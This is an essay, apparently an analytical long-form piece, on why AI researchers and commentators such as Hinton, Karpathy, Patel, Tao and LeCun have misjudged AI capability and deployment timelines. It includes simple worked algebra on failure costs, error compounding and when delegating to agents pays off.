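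According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had meant his prediction to cover only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He went further in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He called it a bad prediction, said he had overlooked the demand for more scans, and admitted, "I didn't know enough about radiologists". His idea of the job came from a former student who didn't much like people and had found a position where he only interpreted scans.

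Hinton worked as closely with the models as anyone in the world, but he was far removed from radiologists' work. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the 2016 talk, similarly says that Hinton had the expertise to judge whether AI could do the diagnostic task, but that the decision to stop training radiologists depended on many things outside that expertise.

Knowing the job seems to matter more than knowing the model when forecasting deployment. Nearly a decade ago Langlotz, a radiologist, said that AI would not replace radiologists, but that radiologists who used it would replace those who didn't. Radiologists had an obvious interest in believing the first part, so being right about it doesn't prove they had good judgement. But the pattern also appeared in METR's trial, where developers who knew the projects expected less help from AI than machine-learning experts did, and their forecasts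 were closer to the result.

In the same interview, Hinton made a new forecast that AI will replace everyone who works in a call centre. He argued that demand for the service won't grow much as it gets cheaper. The interviewer answered that companies using AI for simple requests now let their staff spend longer on difficult ones. Hinton is again predicting the future of a job outside his own field, though this time he has considered demand.

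### When failures are cheap

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks such mistakes are common among specialists in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. He explained why in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, a 2022 essay for the newsletter he writes with Sayash Kapoor. People in every field have selfish reasons to exaggerate, but he thought that many of these specialists sincerely believed their forecasts.

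Part of his explanation is that critics had spent decades telling neural-network researchers what their methods could not do, and the researchers had often proved them wrong. So the researchers tended to dismiss new criticism, even from people who knew a particular profession well. They also believed that a new kind of problem required little more than new training examples, so success with images led them to expect success in medicine.

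Engineers in most industries expect to spend five or ten years turning a successful prototype into a mass-market product, because they keep running into situations they hadn't planned for. Machine learning had mostly been used to place advertisements and recommend products, where mistakes do very little harm, so its specialists had got used to calling a problem solved once a system scored well in the laboratory.

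A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Suppose a system succeeds with probability *p*, a success is worth *b* and a failure costs *c*. Using the system pays if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *c* / *b*

The odds of success have to exceed the cost of a failure divided by the value of a success. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the odds on a given task double every six months. With invented costs, the system becomes worth using at these times:

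| Use | Cost of a failure ÷ value of a success | Success rate needed | When it becomes worth using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a video | 0.02 | 2% | 2.8 years before it succeeds half the time |
| Drafting an email | 1 | 50% | When it succeeds half the time |
| Approving a refund | 100 | 99% | 3.3 years after |
| Making a dangerous driving decision | 100,000 | 99.999% | 8.3 years after |

The first and last uses are 11 years apart, even though the technology improves at the same rate in both. Someone who has only worked on recommendations would have little reason to expect such a delay.

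Narayanan blames bad forecasts on too little contact with serious failure, which is nearly the opposite of the proximity claim. This explanation fits Simon and Minsky, whose programs could fail without hurting anyone, and Brooks, who has had to sell robots that work. It fits the car industry less well, because Ford and BMW had long experience of dangerous failures and both still aimed to have self-driving cars by 2021.

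The essay was also less reliable on capability. Narayanan wrote that discussion of AGI had lost touch with reality, and he criticised the belief that existing neural networks needed only more hardware. ChatGPT appeared a few months later. By October 2026, much larger neural networks had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. These networks also used new training methods, so he was right that hardware alone was not enough. But his readers would hardly have expected such results within four years.

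### Why a large speed-up can bring a small gain

Even where failures do little harm, AI may speed up only one part of a job. For example, Quiroz-Gutierrez describes tools that the company Rad AI designed to save radiologists close to an hour per shift by writing the conclusions of their reports.

The same AI speedup can look much larger to someone watching the code being written than to someone waiting for the finished product. Suppose a software release takes 100 hours, 30 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, those 30 hours become 10. Deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it take as long as before, so the release still takes 80 hours, and the team can produce only 25 percent more releases in the same time.

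Small error rates also add up over a long job. If a model gets each step right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54 percent of the time. A test that scores single steps would make the model look almost ready, but an engineer who needs all 20 steps done correctly would see it fail nearly half the time.

An engineer in either position could be right that AI is less useful than its test scores suggest, and still learn nothing about how fast it is improving. If the next model makes half as many errors per step, it will complete 74 percent of the 20-step jobs.

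### Being right about deployment and wrong about capability

A correct forecast of when an AI system will be widely used doesn't show that the forecaster understood how fast AI was improving. The forecast combines an estimate of when the system will be able to do the task with an estimate of how long adoption will then take, and errors in the two can cancel out. Suppose an engineer in 2022 expects a model to be able to do a certain job in 2035 and companies to adopt it five years later. If the model can do the job by 2027 but adoption takes 13 years, her date of 2040 will be right even though she expected the capability eight years too late and underestimated the adoption delay by the same amount.

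Brooks was right that robotaxis would spread slowly, but he says he had no idea that language models would be the next big development. He also predicted in 2018 that by 2020 newspapers would be writing about the end of the deep learning era. He counts language models as the successor to deep learning that he had forecast, although they are deep neural networks.

Brooks himself distinguishes capability from deployment. His August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* separates the time needed for research, for hype, for deployment at scale and for changing the economy. He heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and he first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, yet in 2026 robotaxis are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco. He thinks people see fast progress in research and wrongly expect the same speed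 in everything that follows.

People also make the opposite combination of errors, so a good record of forecasting either the technology or its effects is weak evidence about the other. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. Hinton expected AI to change radiology much sooner than it did, but in 2023 he said that AI in general was advancing faster than he had thought.

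The argument that experience of failure improves forecasts is weakest where AI has spread quickly. About a billion people were using generative AI less than four years after ChatGPT came out, and even forecasters who expected rapid progress underestimated AI companies' revenue. Brooks, by contrast, wrote that software usually takes 20 years or more to scale up. When a reader suggested that scaling up was getting faster, he replied that people had wrongly thought so about every earlier technology.

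The consequences of failure help explain the difference. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email can read the draft and discard it if it's bad, but a robotaxi's passengers can't check a turn before the car makes it. A robotaxi company also has to buy every car, while chatbot users already own the phone or computer they need.

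## Researchers who changed their view after 2022

Hardly any of the surveys track how one person's views change. But several well-known people publicly changed their minds about AI after ChatGPT appeared and explained why. If we also know how closely each of them was working with current models, their accounts can help test the third prediction, that more contact with failure lowers a person's forecast.

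### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, whose 2016 prediction about radiologists had been much too early, decided in 2023 that his timeline for AI in general had been much too long. As he left Google that May, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. That week he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

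Hinton changed his view mainly because of a comparison with the brain, which has about 100 trillion connections. Large language models at the time had a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 had far more factual knowledge than any person. Hinton had long assumed that making neural networks more like brains would improve them, but he now suspected that they already learned in a better way than brains do. He also pointed out that thousands of copies of one digital model can learn from different data and pool the results, which people can't do.

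An obvious objection to the first half of this argument is that GPT-4 was trained on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may know more because it had more to learn from, and the brain may still learn more from each example. This objection doesn't apply to the point about copies. Neither point has much to do with watching models fail or succeed at a job. Hinton had worked on new learning algorithms at Google and had seen its models up close, including one that could explain why a joke was funny, but he didn't work on fixing chatbots.

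Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, leads a large academic laboratory in Montreal. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take a few years or a couple of decades. He cited the leap made by systems like ChatGPT, which had become hard to distinguish from a person in conversation. In an essay that August, he explained that he had paid so little attention to the dangers before because researchers want to feel good about their work, which makes some thoughts unwelcome. Such a motive could delay a change of mind even in someone who never sees a model fail.

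Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had built small AI programs but mostly watched neural networks from outside, though he saw plenty of their failures because he looked for them. In *The Economist* in June 2022, he described nonsense questions he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. One was when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and GPT-3's answer was October 2016. A year later, he said in a podcast interview that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had always accepted that computers might rival people in principle, but had thought this was too far away to worry about. Since then, AI had reached one supposedly unreachable goal after another, at an accelerating pace, and he now feared that it would soon eclipse humanity.

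He still noticed failures. In *The Atlantic* that same summer, he criticized in detail an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice, and found it nothing like him. His low opinion of the essay was compatible with his alarming forecast, because the forecast was about how fast AI was improving, not how good it already was.

All three changed their views in the same direction within a few months, though one worked at a frontier laboratory, one at a university and one outside the field. If daily work with models had been holding forecasts back, Hofstadter, the one outside the field, should have changed his view first, but if anything the two who built models did.

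### Karpathy's ten years and two months

Andrej Karpathy is a better test because he programs with these models every day and reports the results. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said people should speak of the decade of agents, not the year of agents. By an agent he meant something you could hire like an employee or an intern. He said current agents "just don't work". They couldn't remember what you told them, were poor at operating a computer and lacked intelligence, and he thought fixing these problems would take about ten years.

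Patel asked why ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy answered that it was intuition, drawn from about 15 years of watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. The problems looked solvable but hard, and "it just feels like a decade to me". Part of this intuition came from an early failure at OpenAI, where he had worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. He now thought the project had come far too early because it had no language model to start from. An agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Experience had taught him that people in his field, himself included, had tried to build agents too soon.

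The other part was recent. Karpathy had just spent a little over a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a small version of ChatGPT from start to finish. He found coding agents good at routine code but "not net useful" for this project. Training ran on eight chips that had to keep exchanging results, and Karpathy had written his own routine for this, which the models kept trying to replace with the standard one. They also added defensive checks he didn't want and used outdated commands. When Patel remarked that this mattered for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research, Karpathy agreed that it was why his timelines were a bit longer. Models were bad at writing code that nobody had written before, which new AI systems need.

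This example fits the proximity claim almost exactly, because the practitioner himself says that the failures he meets while debugging lengthen his forecast. He also thought the industry was overrating its models, perhaps to raise money.

In November, Andrej Karpathy was still writing about 80 percent of his code by hand, and by December agents were writing 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. On 26 December he posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He wrote that he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine the new tools properly, and that failing to do so felt like a lack of skill on his part (reproduced in Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy*, 2026). In February he posted that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison,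 2026). By March, he told an interviewer, he had probably not typed a line of code for three months (Fortune, 2026). In May he joined Anthropic's pre-training team, which carries out the large training runs behind its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

Karpathy kept seeing mistakes throughout. In January he listed wrong assumptions that the models never checked, a failure to ask when confused, and 1,000-line constructions that they cut to 100 lines as soon as he complained. He said anyone whose code mattered should watch the models "like a hawk". He may even have met more errors than before. When agents write four times as much of someone's code, the total number of their mistakes falls only if the error rate drops by more than three-quarters. Yet he did not become more pessimistic that winter, which suggests that contact with failure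 is not enough to make a person pessimistic.

He described the change as the crossing of a threshold. Progress doesn't have to be sudden for a user to feel it that way. Suppose an engineer can do a task by hand in 60 minutes. Giving it to an agent takes her ten minutes of instruction and checking, and if the agent fails she spends another 40 minutes undoing the damage before doing the task herself. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, delegating takes on average:

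10 + (1 − *p*) × 100 minutes

This equals 60 when *p* is one half, so she is right to call the agent useless at 40 percent success and to use it every time at 60 percent. If costs scale with the length of the task, she delegates tasks shorter than the model's 50 percent time horizon. Suppose a fifth of her tasks take less than one hour and four-fifths take less than two. Doubling the horizon from one hour to two then raises the share she delegates from 20 percent to 80 percent. Redwood Research gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2025, so this change would take about that long on a smooth trend. It would happen even faster because new models arrive in steps.

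Someone in her position gets very little warning before AI becomes worth using. For years she concludes that it isn't, even as its success rate climbs. This could make her underestimate progress, as in the proximity claim, but her position could also end the error, because she finds out before almost anyone else when that changes.

Karpathy's January post described how he worked and didn't revise his ten-year estimate. Agents that can write most of his code still fall short of the employee he described in October, who remembers instructions and handles any computer task. His estimate of what agents could already do had plainly been too low, or had gone out of date within two months. It is still unclear whether ten years was too long for the full employee. His later enthusiasm, such as a June post quoted by Willison about working software coming "out on a tap", also has to be read with his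 job at Anthropic in mind, but he changed his view about five months before he took that job.

### Patel and the video editor

Patel's own forecasts changed in a similar way, but more slowly. He isn't strictly a practitioner, and says he is not an AI researcher, but he had tried to use language models in his business. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and that the experience had "extended my timelines". He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks.

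He was less worried by the score than by its staying the same. A human editor who gets feedback is better after six months, whereas a model starts afresh each session. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes, a method that would not produce a musician however good the notes were.

Patel used failures to diagnose a missing ability, which is more careful than counting them. Researchers call this ability continual learning, and he saw no obvious way for current methods to supply it soon. He said he would accept an even bet that a model would do his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing receipts by email, and that by 2032 one would learn on the job as easily as a person, in any office work. He also thought some people were too pessimistic because they *hadn't* used the best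 models in the fields they knew best.

By the end of 2025 Patel expected AGI, which he defined as AI that can fully automate 95 percent of knowledge work jobs, "in the next decade or two". In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he described a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her job was to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought this missed the point, because people are valuable for being able to work without a training programme for each small part of their job, and the next laboratory prepares its slides differently. He also called it "super implausible" that an automated AI researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability.

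Eleven months later he had more or less accepted that argument. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said this would take at least most of a decade. He says most of this change came in the three months before he wrote, and cites two kinds of evidence.

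In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models do best, because it rewards persistence and combining known ideas, and because a computer can check whether a new method trains a better model. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that models show little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. He replies that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI companies need results more than new theory.

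The other kind of evidence is measurement inside the laboratories. METR spent three months embedded at Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

These figures support a speed-up, but his forecast requires a larger one. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he imagines one year with as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models are about six years apart, so progress would have to be roughly six times faster than its average over that period. METR found a factor of two relative to the year before, which may itself have been faster than average. The gap is smaller than it looks if faster progress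 leads to further acceleration, as Patel expects, but METR's result can't show that it will.

A reader named Jim had asked Patel whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day, since Jim did and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed with nearly everything Jim implied about current models, saying that they are still worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. The failure that lengthened his timelines in June 2025 is still there, but he now draws a different conclusion from it, and his timelines are much shorter. In 2025 he saw the missing ability as a barrier that people would have to remove, and now he expects AI to help remove it.

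Patel attributes his longer forecast in 2025 to his hundred hours of working with models, but he might have changed his mind that year without them. According to 80,000 Hours, many people who follow AI became excited when reasoning models arrived, then lengthened their timelines again during 2025, when training on checkable problems seemed not to carry over to messier ones. Some of these people presumably hadn't built any transcript tools.

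### The problems that were supposed to last

When the FrontierMath benchmark appeared in November 2024, the best models solved about 2 percent of it. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had seen some of the hardest problems and expected AI to need at least several years to solve them. By September 2026, less than two years later, the best score had reached 94 percent. Even if every problem the top model missed was in the hardest quarter, it had solved about three-quarters of that quarter, so progress was faster than Tao had forecast.

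Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, also interviewed Tao and three others about when AI would do mathematical research. Tao didn't expect AI to do such research unassisted within three to four years. The Fields medallist Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years. He gave little weight to colleagues who thought machines would never truly understand mathematics, because strong chess players had once told him the same thing about chess.

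Tao's reasons were specific and came from watching models work. He said that when an approach failed, current AIs were very bad at learning from it. He suspected that this came from their training data, since mathematicians publish their best proofs and leave out failed attempts. Many areas also had only a dozen relevant papers to learn from. This described the models of 2024 well. Epoch AI added a possibility that none of the four had raised, that reinforcement learning might fill this gap, and labs used it heavily over the next two years. This is an unusually clear example of what Yudkowsky argued in 2017, that experts who see no way forward are estimating how long the job would take with present tools.

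Tao revised his view quickly. In September 2024 he compared a new OpenAI model to a mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student. In March 2026 he called models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics, according to Nicholson's *Terence Tao* (2026), a page published by OpenAI. By August he was asking an audience to assume that AI would soon do a reasonable share of mathematical tasks, and to think about what mathematics is for, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

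He kept some of his doubts. In an interview with Patel reported by Hvylya, he said that teams of people and AI would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer", and that some ingredients were still missing. He had told Epoch AI something similar, and the window he gave then runs until about the end of 2028. Models have solved many problems that people chose for them, but running a research programme unassisted is a different task.

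Tao (2026) wrote in September that AI had flattened the landscape of difficulty in many areas of mathematics, and that nobody could draw a clear line between problems AI can and can't solve. He blamed this partly on the speed of change and partly on AI companies, which don't publish their negative results, so mathematicians saw the successes without the failures, as people do when they watch demonstrations. The manuscripts that OpenAI published in October at least allow a rough estimate of the success rate. 凤凰网 reports that they fell into 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems attempted. If each family settles one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 percent. Someone who read only the manuscripts would not guess that rate, but seeing only the failures would also hide what the model could do.

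Many mathematicians were still astonished. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), which collected responses within days, Tim Santens wrote that he had previously considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found a favourite technique of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another, in the solutions to two very different problems. The page doesn't record what either had predicted beforehand. Both know well how hard the problems are but may know little about the models' daily failures, so their surprise is better evidence that experts judge AI by how hard a task is for people than that seeing models fail makes them pessimistic.

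### Doubts that survived

Yann LeCun ran AI research at Meta for years and left at the end of 2025 to start a company of his own. He thinks that language models are useful but can't lead to human-level AI, because they learn from text and have no working model of the physical world with which to plan. One of his arguments is a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second:

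16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

A small child has seen about as much data as there is in all the text used to train a very large language model, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. Most of what the child has seen concerned how objects move and what happens when you push them.

The argument is a good explanation of why robots lag behind chatbots, but it is less convincing as a claim about the limits of what text can teach. In a January 2022 interview, LeCun gave the example of someone pushing a table with an object resting on it. He said no text spells out that the object moves too, so not even a "GPT-5000" would learn it. Chatbots were answering that question correctly within about a year. Visual data is also very repetitive, so equal numbers of bytes needn't contain equal amounts of information.

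Yann LeCun's timeline for human-level AI is less unusual than his reputation suggests. In October 2024 he wrote that it would take several years if not a decade, possibly much longer, and that this hardly differed from what Sam Altman of OpenAI was saying. He disagrees mainly about how to build it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who once founded a machine-learning company, published an essay in March 2022 called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He holds that neural networks are unreliable on anything far from their training data, that they invent facts because they have no explicit model of the world, and that AI needs to combine neural networks with the rule-based methods of symbolic AI. In 2025 he argued that recent gains supported him, because the best models had begun to run code and use other symbolic tools. He may well be right about the engineering, but this argument makes his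 view hard to refute, since he can count such a system's successes as support for his view and its failures as evidence against his opponents. AI also continued to progress after his 2022 essay. Like Hofstadter before 2023, he collects examples of failures but does not have to fix them.

At the end of 2024, Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, about ten difficult tasks, including writing a prize-worthy book and making a Nobel-level discovery. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $20,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $2,000. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Marcus only if he thinks his chance of losing is below about 9 percent.

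Rich Sutton, a builder and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, shares some of these doubts. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He argues that the world is far more complex than any model of it, so an agent has to keep learning from its own experience. But he considers neural networks' tendency to forget old skills while learning new ones "totally curable", and has founded a laboratory to build agents that keep learning. Patel identified the same missing ability in 2025 and now expects superintelligence by 2030, so recognizing this gap evidently doesn't determine a person's timeline.

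### Comparing the cases

| Person | Contact with current models | Earlier view | Later or present view | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Inside Google, on learning algorithms | 30–50 years or more | 5–20 years (2023) | Models hold more knowledge in fewer connections |
| Bengio | Academic researcher | Decades to centuries | A few years to a couple of decades (2023) | ChatGPT's fluency |
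| Hofstadter | Outsider who looked for flaws | Very far off | Perhaps soon (2023) | "Unreachable" goals kept falling |
| Karpathy | Codes with models daily | Agents in about a decade (October 2025) | Coding agents basically work (February 2026) | His own use |
| Patel | Heavy user, not a researcher | Learning on the job, even odds by 2032 (June 2025) | Superintelligence by 2030 (November 2026) | Mathematics and faster AI research |
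| Tao | Tests models on mathematics | Hardest FrontierMath problems safe for several years (2024) | AI ready for use, people still needed (2026) | Better results |
| LeCun | Ran Meta's AI research until 2025 | Text is not enough (2022) | Same | No model of the physical world |
| Marcus | Outside critic | Deep learning near a wall (2022) | Same | Unreliable on unfamiliar problems |
| Sutton | Builds other kinds of learning system | Doubtful about language models (2025) | Same | No learning from experience |

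The people who shortened their forecasts include some who worked on models, some who used them and one who mostly criticised them. The doubters are just as varied. Contact with failure seems to have lengthened two forecasts in 2025, Karpathy's and Patel's. Neither man kept that view for long, and more of the same contact changed Karpathy's.

The labels "optimist" and "sceptic" also exaggerate how far apart these people were. Karpathy's prediction of a decade, which many listeners found discouraging, pointed to 2035. Hinton's alarming estimate of 5 to 20 years ran from 2028 to 2043, with 2035 near the middle, and LeCun's "several years if not a decade" overlaps it. They were predicting somewhat different developments, and Karpathy wanted to calm an excited industry while Hinton wanted to alert the public.

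Journalists report famous scientists' reversals but seldom report that a famous scientist's view hasn't changed. The AI Impacts surveys provide a check because they didn't select people for having changed their minds. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the famous reversals were in the same direction as the field's. They were also larger. The middle of Hinton's range fell from about 40 years to about 12, a change of 27 or 28 years. People who lengthened their timelines in 2025 got much less attention, so a list drawn from headlines would leave most of them out.

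Memory is another problem, since researchers often describe their earlier view in the same interview as their later one. In March 2023 Hinton told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. Two months later he told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or longer. The questions differed a little, but the second version makes the change look bigger. Hofstadter was already afraid of AI before 2022. His former student, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, opens her 2019 book on AI with a 2014 meeting at Google where he told the engineers that their work terrified him. His fear in 2023 was stronger and concerned the near future.

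Karpathy's account is better supported. In October 2026 he recalled that less than a year earlier he had been typing code character by character and pressing Tab to complete a few lines now and then, according to 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*. He had described his habits to Patel in almost the same words at the time. But an accurate memory of what he did doesn't establish why his opinion changed, since by December 2025 he had better models, more practice with them and many colleagues saying the same thing.

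Very few of these people made forecasts that can be scored. Hinton and Bengio gave ranges too wide to be proved wrong for many years. Tao's prediction about FrontierMath and LeCun's about the table have turned out wrong, and Patel's about the tax return can be checked in 2028. The next large set of forecasts can be checked sooner. It comes from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), which in November 2026 brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's odds are one to four, so evidence four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if Erdil is right would bring Erdil to even odds. Even Erdil expects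 that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game sold on Steam and fold laundry with a robot's hands at about human speed.
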